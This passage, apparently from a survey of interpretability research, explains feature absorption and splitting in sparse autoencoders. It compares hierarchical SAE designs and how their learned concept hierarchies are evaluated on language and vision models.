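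Sparsity can also remove the parent latent in a real hierarchy. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare the cost of giving each child a latent with that of using one latent for the parent. In their model, every child's vector is the parent's vector plus a residual of length α, and the residuals are at right angles. If k children are present and each active latent costs λ, the child latents cost λk. The parent latent costs λ + α²k, because it loses the residuals. The parent is cheaper only if

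$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With α² = 0.25 and two children present, the threshold is 0.5. With one child present, the child latent gives a lower loss for any value of λ. If every input contains only one kind of bird, the loss therefore doesn't favor keeping a general bird latent in an SAE with enough latents. Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only solution "absorption", but in that solution the specific latents disappear and the general one remains, which is the reverse of what the first-letter test measures.

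On the other reading, splitting reveals structure in the representation. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a model has clusters of similar, very specific features, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with a single latent. Dictionaries of different sizes would then show the same structure at different levels of detail. The toy models give some support to using absorption to reveal structure too, because it affected the nested pair but not the independent concepts. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch absorption creates between encoder and decoder could help identify parent and child concepts.

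Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on WordNet families in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's dictionary matched the family's shared direction than the directions of its children. In families not used to develop the measure, the differences followed the order their theory predicts, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. Randomly assembled families did not show this pattern.

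This suggests that the dictionaries reflect families of related words, but the test has weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues developed this measure after finding that family size dominated the preregistered one, and they did not match the random families for word frequency. Their argument against hedging also fails, because it relies on the encoder and decoder vectors being closely aligned (median cosine 0.94), and hedging changes both in the same way.

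Both readings can be right about different latents, so a split alone does not establish an is-a relation. It is also not enough that one latent fires whenever another does, because, as Cao and colleagues point out, very common latents would then appear to be parents of many unrelated ones.

Synthetic data could separate the two explanations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides data with a known hierarchy and known correlations. Researchers could train SAEs of increasing size on these data and on a version with the same concept frequencies but no hierarchy. If both produced equally tree-like splits, the training objective would be responsible. If the splits followed the true parents and mostly disappeared without the hierarchy, they would be evidence of hierarchy in the data. The frequencies have to match because rare concepts may be harder to learn for reasons unrelated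 to hierarchy. In Plascencia's data, a nested child occurs in one input in 1,024 and other concepts in one in 32, so researchers cannot separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

To test whether a latent in a language model represents a true child of a more general concept, a researcher could subtract the supposed parent's direction from the latent's vector and check where the remainder occurs. Subtracting "blue" from a "blue square" latent leaves "square", which also occurs in red squares, so "blue square" is not a true child of "blue". If "owl" is a true child of "bird", the remainder after subtracting "bird" should hardly ever occur without "bird".

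## Sparse autoencoders designed to keep a hierarchy

An ordinary SAE can lower its loss by leaving the bird latent off whenever an owl latent fires. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several designs meant to prevent this. Some change the loss or the encoder, and others add links between latents. Two reuse an older rule that a specific latent may be active only if the general latent above it is also active.

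### Hierarchical sparse coding

The rule comes from work on sparse coding, which also rebuilds an input from a few dictionary vectors but has no encoder. Instead, it finds the activations by solving an optimisation problem for every input. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arranged the dictionary in a tree and solved

$$\min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\ \tfrac12\|\mathbf x-D\boldsymbol\alpha\|^2+\lambda\sum_{g}\omega_g\|\boldsymbol\alpha_g\|$$

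Here D is the dictionary and **α** is the list of activations. Each node of the tree has a group g, which contains the node and all its descendants. The group's weight is ω_g, and its size ‖**α**_g‖ can be the largest activation in the group. Zhao and colleagues introduced this penalty in 2009. It tends to set whole groups to zero, which removes a node together with everything below it, so the nodes that remain active have active ancestors.

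The penalty also reverses the incentive for absorption. Let **p** be the bird direction and **c** the direction that sets owls apart, as before, so that an owl is **p** + **c**. The bird node's group contains bird and owl, and the owl node's group contains only owl. With all weights equal to 1, the two ways of representing an owl cost:

| Activations on an owl | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
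| Separate latents: bird 1, owl 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Absorption: bird 0, owl 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |

An active owl latent already adds to the cost of the bird's group, so switching off the bird latent saves nothing.

Jenatton and colleagues trained dictionaries on 50,000 small patches of photographs, then used them to fill in missing pixels in other patches. The tree-structured dictionary had about 4% less error than a flat one when half the pixels were missing, and about 9% less when 90% were missing. This shows that the tree constraint helps when many pixels are missing, but not that the patches form a taxonomy. The learned trees often had smooth patterns near the root and fine patterns near the leaves, and a fine pattern is not a kind of smooth pattern.

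Jenatton and colleagues also learned a tree of 13 topics from 1,714 machine-learning papers. Common function words were at the root, with subfields such as neuroscience and learning theory below. In a separate test, tree and flat dictionaries performed about equally well at sorting newsgroup posts, so the tree's main benefit for text was that it was easier to read. They also note that the rule can fail when activations cannot be negative, as in their text model and in most SAEs, because a parent's activation may be cut to zero while its child stays active.

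### Nested dictionaries

The designer of a sparse-coding tree has to choose its shape in advance. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues, does without a tree and only puts the latents in order. The SAE has to rebuild the input from its first m latents alone, for several values of m:

$$\mathcal L(\mathbf x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\big\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}^{(m)}\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

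Here **x̂**⁽ᵐ⁾ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, 𝓜 is the set of dictionary sizes, and the last term helps unused latents become active. The largest size in 𝓜 is the full dictionary. Early latents are used in every reconstruction, so they lower the loss most if they represent something common.

Suppose the first latent is the bird latent, the second is the owl latent, and 𝓜 contains the sizes 1 and 2. On an owl, the errors are:

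| | Bird latent fires | Bird latent does not fire |
|---|---:|---:|
| First latent alone | ‖**c**‖² = 1 | ‖**p** + **c**‖² = 2 |
| Both latents | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the error in the second row, which absorption does not increase. When the error in the first row is added, absorption doubles the total. This protects against absorption only if some dictionary size in 𝓜 includes one of the two latents but not the other. If the smallest dictionary already contains both the bird and owl latents, the owl latent can absorb the bird latent as it would in an ordinary SAE.

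Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents but let it vary between inputs. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

| | Nested dictionaries | BatchTopK |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
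| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The loss in reconstruction is small. When the reconstruction replaced the original representation, the language model predicted text about as well with either SAE, at least when the SAEs used many latents. Training took about 50% longer.

The same effect occurs in a smaller example, with a more natural concept than spelling. Among SAEs trained on a model of children's stories, one with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents kept both the general latent and the one for "Lily".

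Experiments that varied the design support the explanation. Giving the small dictionaries less weight in the loss improved the model's predictions but increased absorption. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five also increased absorption, and using ten reduced it slightly but harmed reconstruction. But nested SAEs did no better than other designs on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know the true features of the board.

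The small dictionaries also increase hedging. In the earlier example, where owls make up 20% of birds, the best single vector for all birds contains 24% as much **c** as **p**. If we add the error of a two-latent dictionary whose second latent fires only on owls, this falls to 12%, so some hedging remains.

A nested SAE also does not record which latents belong together. To draw a tree, Bussmann and colleagues compared the activations of latents in separate SAEs of different sizes. Some latents matched several parents, and the researchers kept only the best match to make the tree easier to read. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that nested training also does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear across training runs or levels of sparsity.

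### Nested sparsity

A second design called a Matryoshka SAE varies the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew et al., 2025) develops it for CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, to address problems with the two usual ways of making an SAE sparse. The L1 penalty makes activations too small. If the true activation is 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per unit, the loss is lowest at 0.95. A fixed limit on the number of active latents avoids this but allows every image the same number, however simple or complex the image is.

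In the nested-sparsity design, the SAE rebuilds the input several times, using only its few most active latents at first and more each time. Nested dictionaries protect general concepts, but in the owl example the nested-sparsity loss favours absorption. Suppose the limits are one and two active latents. With separate bird and owl latents, the error on an owl is 1 under the first limit and 0 under the second. With absorption, the owl latent supplies **p** + **c** by itself, so the error is 0 under both.

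Nested sparsity ranks latents by how strongly they fire on a particular image, so a very specific latent can come first. A nested dictionary instead gives each latent a fixed place. Nested sparsity also does not assign parents or fix a number of levels, so any hierarchy has to come from comparing the latents afterward.

### Matching pursuit

An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time:

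1. Start with a residual **r** equal to the input minus the offset.
2. Choose the latent whose dictionary vector **d** has the largest dot product with **r**.
3. Use this dot product as the latent's activation, and subtract (**r**·**d**)**d** from **r**.
4. Repeat with the new residual, up to a maximum number of latents.

Suppose the residual starts as 2**p** + **c** and the dictionary contains **p** and **c**. The algorithm first chooses the bird latent, with an activation of 2. This leaves **c**, so it then chooses the owl latent, with an activation of 1.

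Because **d** has length 1, the new residual is at right angles to the vector just chosen:

$$\big(\mathbf r-(\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf d)\,\mathbf d\big)\cdot\mathbf d=\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf d-\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf d=0$$

The next latent therefore has to explain something that the last one could not. This suits a dictionary with conditional orthogonality, in which the directions for parents are at right angles to those for their children, but siblings need not be perpendicular to each other. Park and colleagues predicted a right angle between the vector for "animal" and the step from animal to bird. The algorithm guarantees only that the remainder is at a right angle to the most recently chosen direction, since a later subtraction can bring back part of an earlier one.

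Choosing latents in sequence does not ensure that general ones come first. If the dictionary contains the bird vector **p** and the absorbed owl vector (**p** + **c**)/√2, an owl's dot products with them are 1 and 1.41. The algorithm chooses the owl latent first, which reconstructs the owl completely, so the bird latent does not fire.

The evidence on matching pursuit SAEs is mixed. According to Cao and colleagues, the design recovered the hierarchy in artificial data with correlations within and between levels, which a nested-dictionary SAE did not fully recover. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction of the designs compared, but it had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary SAE, and its latents overlapped more. They were testing it as a rival to their own design, which is a reason for some caution, but the owl example suggests why absorption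 could occur.

### Small SAEs under general latents

If a specific latent should fire only with its parent, the simplest solution is to place it inside the parent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, gave every general latent its own small SAE, which runs only when the general latent is active. Their reconstruction is

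$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\sum_{j\in K}\Big(z_j\mathbf d_j+U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\mathbf x)\Big)$$

K contains the 32 most active general latents, and z_j and **d**_j are the activation and dictionary vector of general latent j. The matrix V_j reduces the input to four or eight numbers, the small SAE activates one of its 16 or 64 specific latents, and U_j converts the result back to full size. The designers call the small SAEs experts, and the whole model is an expert H-SAE.

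The structure follows the geometry reported by Park and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this design. Each expert in an H-SAE starts from the parent's vector and adds a step towards the child, so "corgi" becomes "dog" plus what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Only one child per parent can be active at a time, which reflects the idea that a dog belongs to only one breed.

The gate rules out complete absorption within a family, because an owl latent inside the bird expert cannot fire unless the bird latent does. But the bird latent could fire weakly while the owl latent supplied most of the bird direction. This is soft absorption, in which both latents stay active but the parent weakens as the child grows. To discourage it, the loss includes the error of the general latents alone, with a weight of 0.1:

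$$\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\|^2+0.1\,\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}^{\text{general}}\|^2$$

The loss also includes smaller terms for sparsity and for overlap between general latents. None of this prevents absorption between two general latents, so if "bird" and "owl" both end up at the top level, the "owl" latent can still activate in place of the "bird" latent on some inputs.

Muchane and colleagues trained the model on a billion representations that Gemma-2-2B produced from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The version with 64 specific latents per expert reconstructed them about as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times as much computation. It needs less because it runs only 32 of the small SAEs for each input. However, the expert H-SAE can have 64 active latents, 32 general and 32 specific, whereas the ordinary SAE had 32. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker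 sparsity rather than the hierarchy.

Absorption on the first-letter test was also lower and grew more slowly with dictionary size. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. Two versions with no latents in common would differ in 16. English and French differed in 8.4 on average with the expert H-SAE and 9.8 with the ordinary SAE, and the other language pairs showed similar gaps. The H-SAE's general latents therefore seem to depend somewhat less on the language of the text, although about half of those for English and French still differed.

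In the examples, the specific latents do not always represent kinds of the general concept. One general latent fires on marriage and has specific latents for divorce and engagement, neither of which is a kind of marriage. Another represents the San Francisco Bay Area and has a specific latent for Stanford, a place within it. The architecture requires only that a specific latent fire with its general latent, so the specific latent can represent a part, place or related topic as well as a kind.

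### A forest of linked SAEs

Parent and child latents can also belong to separate SAEs. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four SAEs together on Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Most latents in the larger dictionaries have a parent in the next smaller one, so the links form many trees. Luo and colleagues treat feature splitting as evidence of hierarchy in the model and try to organise it, whereas the designers of nested dictionaries try to reduce splitting.

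Each SAE has to rebuild the input by itself. A second term in the loss compares what a parent contributes with the total contribution of its children:

$$\Big\|\mathbf f_p(\mathbf x)-\sum_{c\in C(p)}\mathbf f_c(\mathbf x)\Big\|^2$$

Here **f** is a latent's activation multiplied by its dictionary vector, and C(p) is the set of the parent's children. An owl latent in the larger SAE has to represent **p** + **c** by itself, because the bird latent is in a different SAE. On an owl, this term is 1 if the bird latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. This difference of 1 is the same as for nested dictionaries, but Luo and colleagues give the term a weight of only 0.01.

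Training also randomly replaces the outputs of 5% of parent latents at a time with the combined output of their children. The reconstruction gets worse if the children's combined output differs from the parent's.

Training reassigns each latent's parent every 5,000 steps, choosing the latent in the next smaller SAE whose encoder row is most similar. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent, since some concepts may not belong under any broader one. Other similarity measures, including how often latents fire together, made little difference.

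Reconstruction was almost unaffected, with the largest SAE explaining 71.0% of the variance and a separately trained one explaining 71.2%. The largest SAE's absorption score improved from 0.84 to 0.92 (higher is better), but the smallest SAE scored slightly worse than its separately trained counterpart. This fits the earlier finding that absorption grows with dictionary size.

To test the links, Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted the mismatches. The full design had a mismatch score of 21.3. The score rose to 29.7 without the parent-child term but only to 22.2 when only the random substitution was left out, so the parent-child term reduces mismatches more. Links made afterwards between separately trained SAEs did worse, as we would expect, because those SAEs had not been trained to match.

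A language model also judged more of the forest HSAE's links to be valid hierarchical relations. In one tree, a latent for time has children for daily and longer periods, and the daily latent has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as morning. In another, a latent for scientific disciplines has one child for names such as "biology" and another for text containing the word "science". The first child covers a narrower group of concepts, but the second mainly responds to a word. Unlike the expert H-SAE, the forest HSAE allows a child to fire without its parent.

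### Why co-activation is not enough

Researchers often look for parents by checking which latents fire together. If a child is a special case of its parent, the parent should be active whenever the child is. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and define it as

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{inputs on which parent and child both fire}}{\text{inputs on which the child fires}}$$

Unrelated latents can have high coverage. In one SAE, latent 1343 fires mainly on expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Measured by coverage, it has three children, two of which fire on more specific expressions of time. The third fires on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It has perfect coverage because the time latent also fires weakly on those words.

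Very common latents cause a similar problem. Another latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it had perfect coverage for most of the rarer latents that the researchers could interpret. Coverage would be about 20% if it fired independently of them, so the activations were statistically connected, but that does not make one concept a kind of the other.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on the dictionary vectors. They train a linear probe to find the direction **d**\* of the child's concept, and compare it with the vectors of both latents:

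$$S=\min\big(\mathbf d^{*}\cdot\mathbf d_{\text{child}},\ \mathbf d^{*}\cdot\mathbf d_{\text{parent}}\big)$$

For an owl, **d**\* is (**p** + **c**)/√2. If the parent is **p** and the child is **c**, both dot products are 0.71, so S = 0.71. If the supposed parent is a time latent whose vector is at right angles to the owl direction, S = 0. In the real example, the party latent scored much lower with the time latent than the other two children did.

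Both conditions are necessary. When an owl latent has fully absorbed the bird direction, S is still 0.71, but coverage is 0 because the bird latent never fires on owls. However, meeting both conditions does not prove an is-a relation. The "blue square" latent described earlier would meet them as a child of "blue", although colours and shapes combine freely in that example.

### Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues built their own design, Tree SAE, around the two conditions. It divides one dictionary into two or four levels and gives each latent at most one parent at a higher level. A gate enforces coverage:

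$$f_i^{*}(\mathbf x)=\begin{cases}f_i(\mathbf x)&\text{if the parent is active}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Latents without a parent have no gate. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from using the first level, the first two levels, and so on. It has the same form as the nested-dictionary loss and gives full weight to the error from the general latents alone, whereas the expert H-SAE gives that error a weight of 0.1. Cao and colleagues prove that this loss, combined with the gate, pushes the parent's vector to align with the child's concept.

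Because of the gate, a child with a rarely active parent gets few chances to learn and may never fire. Tree SAE therefore periodically moves inactive children to other parents. For each parent, it adds up the training loss on inputs where that parent is active and divides the total by the parent's number of children to get a share per child. It assigns children so that the smallest share is as large as possible. For instance, if two parents have losses of 12 and 6 and there are three children, the first parent gets two children and the second gets one, so every child has a share of 6.

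Only latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens move to a new parent. The new parent is one with much error left to explain, whether or not its meaning fits. The child has to develop a suitable meaning later, as the gate and the loss shape what it learns.

The main tests used GPT-2 small and dictionaries of 24,000 latents. Tree SAE performed about as well as nested dictionaries on splitting and absorption, and reconstructed the representations better than nested dictionaries or an ordinary SAE. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not just copies of each other. Tree SAE also had more parent-child pairs that met both conditions. This is evidence that training achieved its aim, but it is not an independent test, because Cao and colleagues designed the loss to satisfy the conditions they measured.

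Some links in the finished trees still fail the vector condition, and many latents never fire despite the reassignment. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate that would reduce a child's activation, instead of setting it to zero, when its parent is off.

### What the designs fix in advance

The designs differ in how much of the hierarchy the researcher has to choose before training. The reconstruction results come from different models, layers and levels of sparsity, so they can be compared only within each row.

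| Design | Fixed in advance | Levels | How latents get parents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical sparse coding | The whole tree | 3 or 4 in the pixel tests | From their place in the tree | 4–9% less error than a flat dictionary on missing pixels |
| Nested dictionaries | Dictionary sizes | 5 | They have none, so researchers infer links later | 70% of variance, against 72% |
| Matching pursuit | Maximum active latents | None | They have none | Best in the tests by Cao and colleagues |
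| Expert H-SAE | Number of children per general latent | 2 | Fixed before training | Better than an ordinary SAE, with up to twice as many active latents |
| Forest HSAE | Dictionary sizes and the share without parents | 4 | By similarity, updated every 5,000 steps | 71.0% of variance, against 71.2% |
| Tree SAE | Number of latents at each level | 2 or 4 | Assigned during training, with inactive children moved | Better than an ordinary SAE |

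Imposing a hierarchy therefore need not make reconstruction much worse. But the depth of the tree is weak evidence about the data, because a design with four levels will produce four levels whether the concepts have two or ten. To test whether a tree is the right shape, researchers would have to train the same design on data without a hierarchy, or compare it with designs that assume a different structure.

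All the designs with explicit links also allow at most one parent per latent. This is a problem for concepts with two parents, such as a piano, which is both an instrument and a piece of furniture. If Tree SAE places the piano latent under "instrument", the gate will switch it off in a furniture catalogue where the instrument latent does not fire. Adding a second piano latent under "furniture" would solve this, but the dictionary would then have two latents for one concept.

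## Comparative tests of the hierarchies that sparse autoencoders find

The groups that proposed hierarchical SAEs tested them in different ways. Luo and colleagues, for example, counted mismatches between parents and children, while Muchane and colleagues used examples to show what their specific latents mean. An earlier paper, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), compared how often parents fire with their children and how often children fire with each other. Grandien and colleagues tested six types of SAE on the same images with the same measures, and they had no design of their own to favour in the comparison.

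### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements, which they illustrate with the concept "tennis" and its children "tennis racket" and "tennis serve":

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can tell that the tennis latent stands for tennis |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are related through tennis |
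| Activation implication | Whenever the racket latent fires, the tennis latent fires too |
| Activation dominance | The tennis latent fires at least as strongly as the racket latent |
| Frequent refinement | When the tennis latent fires, one of its children often fires too |
| Conditional correlation | The more strongly a child fires, the more strongly the tennis latent fires |

Dominance and refinement only have to hold on average. For example, a racket may be for squash, and an empty tennis court may not need a more specific latent.

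Let a_p be the parent's activation on an image and a_c the child's. The metrics for the last four requirements are:

$$\text{implication}=P(a_p>0\mid a_c>0)$$

$$\text{dominance}=P(a_p\ge a_c\mid a_p>0,\ a_c>0)$$

$$\text{refinement frequency}=P(\text{some child fires}\mid a_p>0)$$

$$\text{conditional correlation}=\rho\big(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\big)$$

The correlation ρ compares rankings instead of raw values, and it covers only images on which at least one child fires. Suppose that the racket latent is the only child and that the two latents fire on five photographs as follows:

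| Photograph | Tennis | Racket |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

The racket latent fires on four photographs and the tennis latent on three of those, so implication is 75%. Both fire on photographs 1 to 3, and the tennis latent is at least as strong on two of them, so dominance is 67%. The racket latent fires on three of the four photographs where the tennis latent fires, so refinement frequency is 75%. The conditional correlation is −1 because the tennis latent gets weaker every time the racket latent gets stronger.

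The other three requirements concern meaning. Grandien and colleagues estimate it from image embeddings, the vectors that an image model computes for whole images or patches. They score each latent by the average similarity between the images on which it fires, giving more weight to stronger activations, and count a child as more specific than its parent if its score is higher. For example, a latent for rackets should score higher than one for tennis, because pictures of rackets have more in common with each other than pictures of tennis do.

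### How the comparison worked

The six types were an ordinary SAE with a fixed number of active latents, the two Matryoshka designs, matching pursuit, the expert H-SAE, and EWG-SAE, which divides the dictionary into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. Each had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time. Grandien and colleagues trained them on representations from three models: CLIP; DINOv2, which learned from images without text; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. All the images came from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. For CLIP and DINOv2, the researchers used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to evaluate them.

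Only the expert H-SAE comes with explicit links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues used a method that Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, had introduced. It links parent i to child j if the following ratio is high enough:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{x:\ i\text{ and }j\text{ fire}}a_j(x)}{\sum_{x:\ j\text{ fires}}a_j(x)}$$

Grandien and colleagues required at least 90% of a child latent's total activation to occur while its parent was active. They also removed very small hierarchies, latents with hundreds of children, and direct links that a longer path already implied.

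In the tennis example, the ratio is (1 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.6, so the method would not link the two latents. A pair with a lot of absorption is therefore left out of the graph instead of lowering the graph's score. The results for these designs cover only the links that remain, whereas the results for the expert H-SAE cover every link it contains.

### Mostly two levels

On CLIP, the resulting graphs had these shapes, averaged over three training runs:

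| Design | Latents in the graph | Maximum number of levels | Latents at the third level or below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SAE | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested-dictionary Matryoshka | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested-sparsity Matryoshka | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Expert H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |

In most SAE designs, nearly all latents are on two levels of the hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues treat the nested-sparsity SAE as the exception, but the contrast is weaker on DINOv2. On that model, 16% of the nested-sparsity SAE's latents were at the third level or below, compared with 12% of the ordinary SAE's.

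Many of the extra latents may also be near-duplicates. In the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP, about 1,700 latents shared more than half of their images with a sibling. The second level was clearly more specific than the first, but deeper levels differed little in specificity. The SAE therefore separates fewer degrees of generality than it has levels.

General and specific latents co-activated most often in this design, even though the owl example in the previous section suggested that nested sparsity would favour absorption. This may be because the example allowed only one or two active latents, whereas the limits in this test ranged from 64 to 6,144. When so many latents can be active, there is less to gain in training from dropping the general one.

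The ordinary SAE's linked latents scored surprisingly well on meaning, as measured by specificity and sibling similarity, although nothing in its training encouraged a hierarchy. But its parents and children were inconsistent in strength, and the children seldom fired when their parents did. The nested-dictionary SAE had better co-activation, but its latents were so general that their specificity scores were close to those of random images.

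### Soft absorption

Every design showed soft absorption, in which a parent latent stays active but weakens as its child gets stronger. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every design with a graph, but each of these designs had many parents with a negative correlation.

Soft absorption can arise from the same incentive as the complete kind. Suppose an SAE has absorbed half of the bird direction **p** into its owl latent, so the bird latent's encoder row is **p** − 0.5**c**. If an owl's representation is **p** + β**c**, where β measures how strongly the owl-specific part is present, then

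$$a_{\text{bird}}=(\mathbf p-0.5\,\mathbf c)\cdot(\mathbf p+\beta\,\mathbf c)=1-0.5\beta$$

As the owl latent's activation β rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5, the bird latent's activation falls from 0.75 to 0.5 to 0.25, and at β = 2 the bird latent stops firing. The reconstruction stays perfect because the owl latent supplies the missing part of **p**. A user who reads the bird latent as a measure of how birdlike an image is would rank the clearest owls as the least birdlike.

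A negative correlation does not always mean absorption. A close-up of a racket in a shop gives strong evidence of a racket and weak evidence of tennis, so the tennis latent should be weak. Grandien and colleagues give a similar example, an image that shows an egg more clearly than it shows that a chicken laid it. The first-letter test avoids this problem by using a probe to confirm that the parent concept is present. Applying the same check to soft absorption would show whether the bird direction stays strong in the representation while the bird latent weakens.

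Dominance also depends on scale. If the owl-specific part of a representation is twice as long as the bird part, separate bird and owl latents will have activations of 1 and 2, so the pair fails the test even though nothing has been absorbed.

### Swimming pools and billiard tables

In the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP, one general latent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look quite different, but English uses the word "pool" for all of them and CLIP learned from captions, so the grouping reflects an ambiguous word rather than a taxonomy of objects. Another general latent groups many kinds of birds with angels, probably because angels have wings.

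The metrics can miss such errors because the similarity scores come from image embeddings. If CLIP gives swimming pools and billiard tables similar embeddings, the two will also score as good siblings. Human ratings or embeddings from a model trained without text would be a more independent check.

To test the scores, Grandien and colleagues applied them to the ImageNet hierarchy, treating each class as a latent that fires on exactly its own images. The child was more specific than the parent in 94% of links, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. This shows that the scores agree with a known taxonomy when every latent is a perfect detector. It does not test the four co-activation metrics or show that the scores would reject a false taxonomy. For example, "dogs on grass" would probably count as more specific than "dogs", although it is not a kind of dog.

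*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* uses ImageNet's taxonomy more directly, comparing it with SAE latents from vision models, and reports that the latents reveal hierarchical structure. The comparison does not rely on embedding similarity, but it does depend on the choices of WordNet's editors.

The ranking of designs changed little when Grandien and colleagues varied the threshold for links or replaced co-activation with a measure based on cosine similarity. The main trends also held across the three image models. But all the data were images, so the results may not apply to SAEs trained on text.

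### Matching pursuit and the expert H-SAE

Costa and colleagues proposed matching pursuit to recover hierarchical concepts. It did so in artificial data, but in this test it produced no graph on CLIP or DINOv2, and at most one parent with its children on Gemma-4. But it reconstructed the representations best, leaving 6% of the variance in CLIP's representations unexplained, compared with 11% for the ordinary SAE.

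Part of the gap comes from how the graph is built. Matching pursuit subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next, so similar latents seldom fire together, and a method based on co-activation finds few links. Grandien and colleagues also ran a fixed 64 steps on every image instead of stopping when the reconstruction was good enough. The later steps may have added latents that explain only small remaining errors.

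But the graph method does not fully explain the result. When the researchers used cosine similarity instead, they got a graph with about 500 latents, in which the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of links, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Cao and colleagues had also found more absorption in matching pursuit than in an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 small, so two comparisons on different data count against matching pursuit's hierarchy. Its success on artificial data may depend on directions that fit the algorithm's assumptions.

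The expert H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its children fire with their parents by design, but often had no clear meaning. One parent covered kitchens and living rooms, while its children fired on images with no obvious connection to either. The specificity scores were close to random, and parents were almost always more specific than their children.

Muchane and colleagues had reported meaningful families of latents and good reconstruction, with several differences that could explain the gap:

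- They trained on text. The image test used a much smaller data set, which may not have been enough for the specific latents.
- They showed selected families, and their tests of absorption and translation did not measure whether children are more specific than their parents.
- In the image test, 32 of only 361 general latents fired on each image, so an average general latent fired on about 9% of all images. A latent that fires most strongly on kitchens may therefore also fire weakly on many other scenes, and its children could specialise in those.

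The expert H-SAE's reconstruction advantage also disappeared once both designs had the same number of active latents. It left 11.5% of the variance unexplained on CLIP, compared with 11.0% for the ordinary SAE, and 26% on DINOv2, compared with 20%. This supports the suspicion that its extra active latents accounted for some of its earlier advantage.

### How people and a language model judged the links

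Wittenmayer and colleagues designed their graph method for image patches and warned that using it on whole images would link things that merely appear together, such as cows and fields. Grandien and colleagues applied it to whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, which may have produced some false links. Their Gemma-4 data consisted of patches and showed similar trends, so false links are unlikely to explain the overall ranking. However, the Gemma-4 data came from layer 26 of 35, where each patch's representation may already contain information from the rest of the image.

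Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents on about two billion patch embeddings from CLIP. They linked latents at a threshold of 0.75, which they chose by inspecting the resulting hierarchies. The links include both kinds and parts, so "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can both be children of "turtle".

As a test of the links, online workers used a five-point scale to rate how related the two latents were in each of 990 linked pairs and 110 random ones. For each latent, the workers saw the three images on which it fired most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted. They rated most linked pairs "mostly" or "fully" related.

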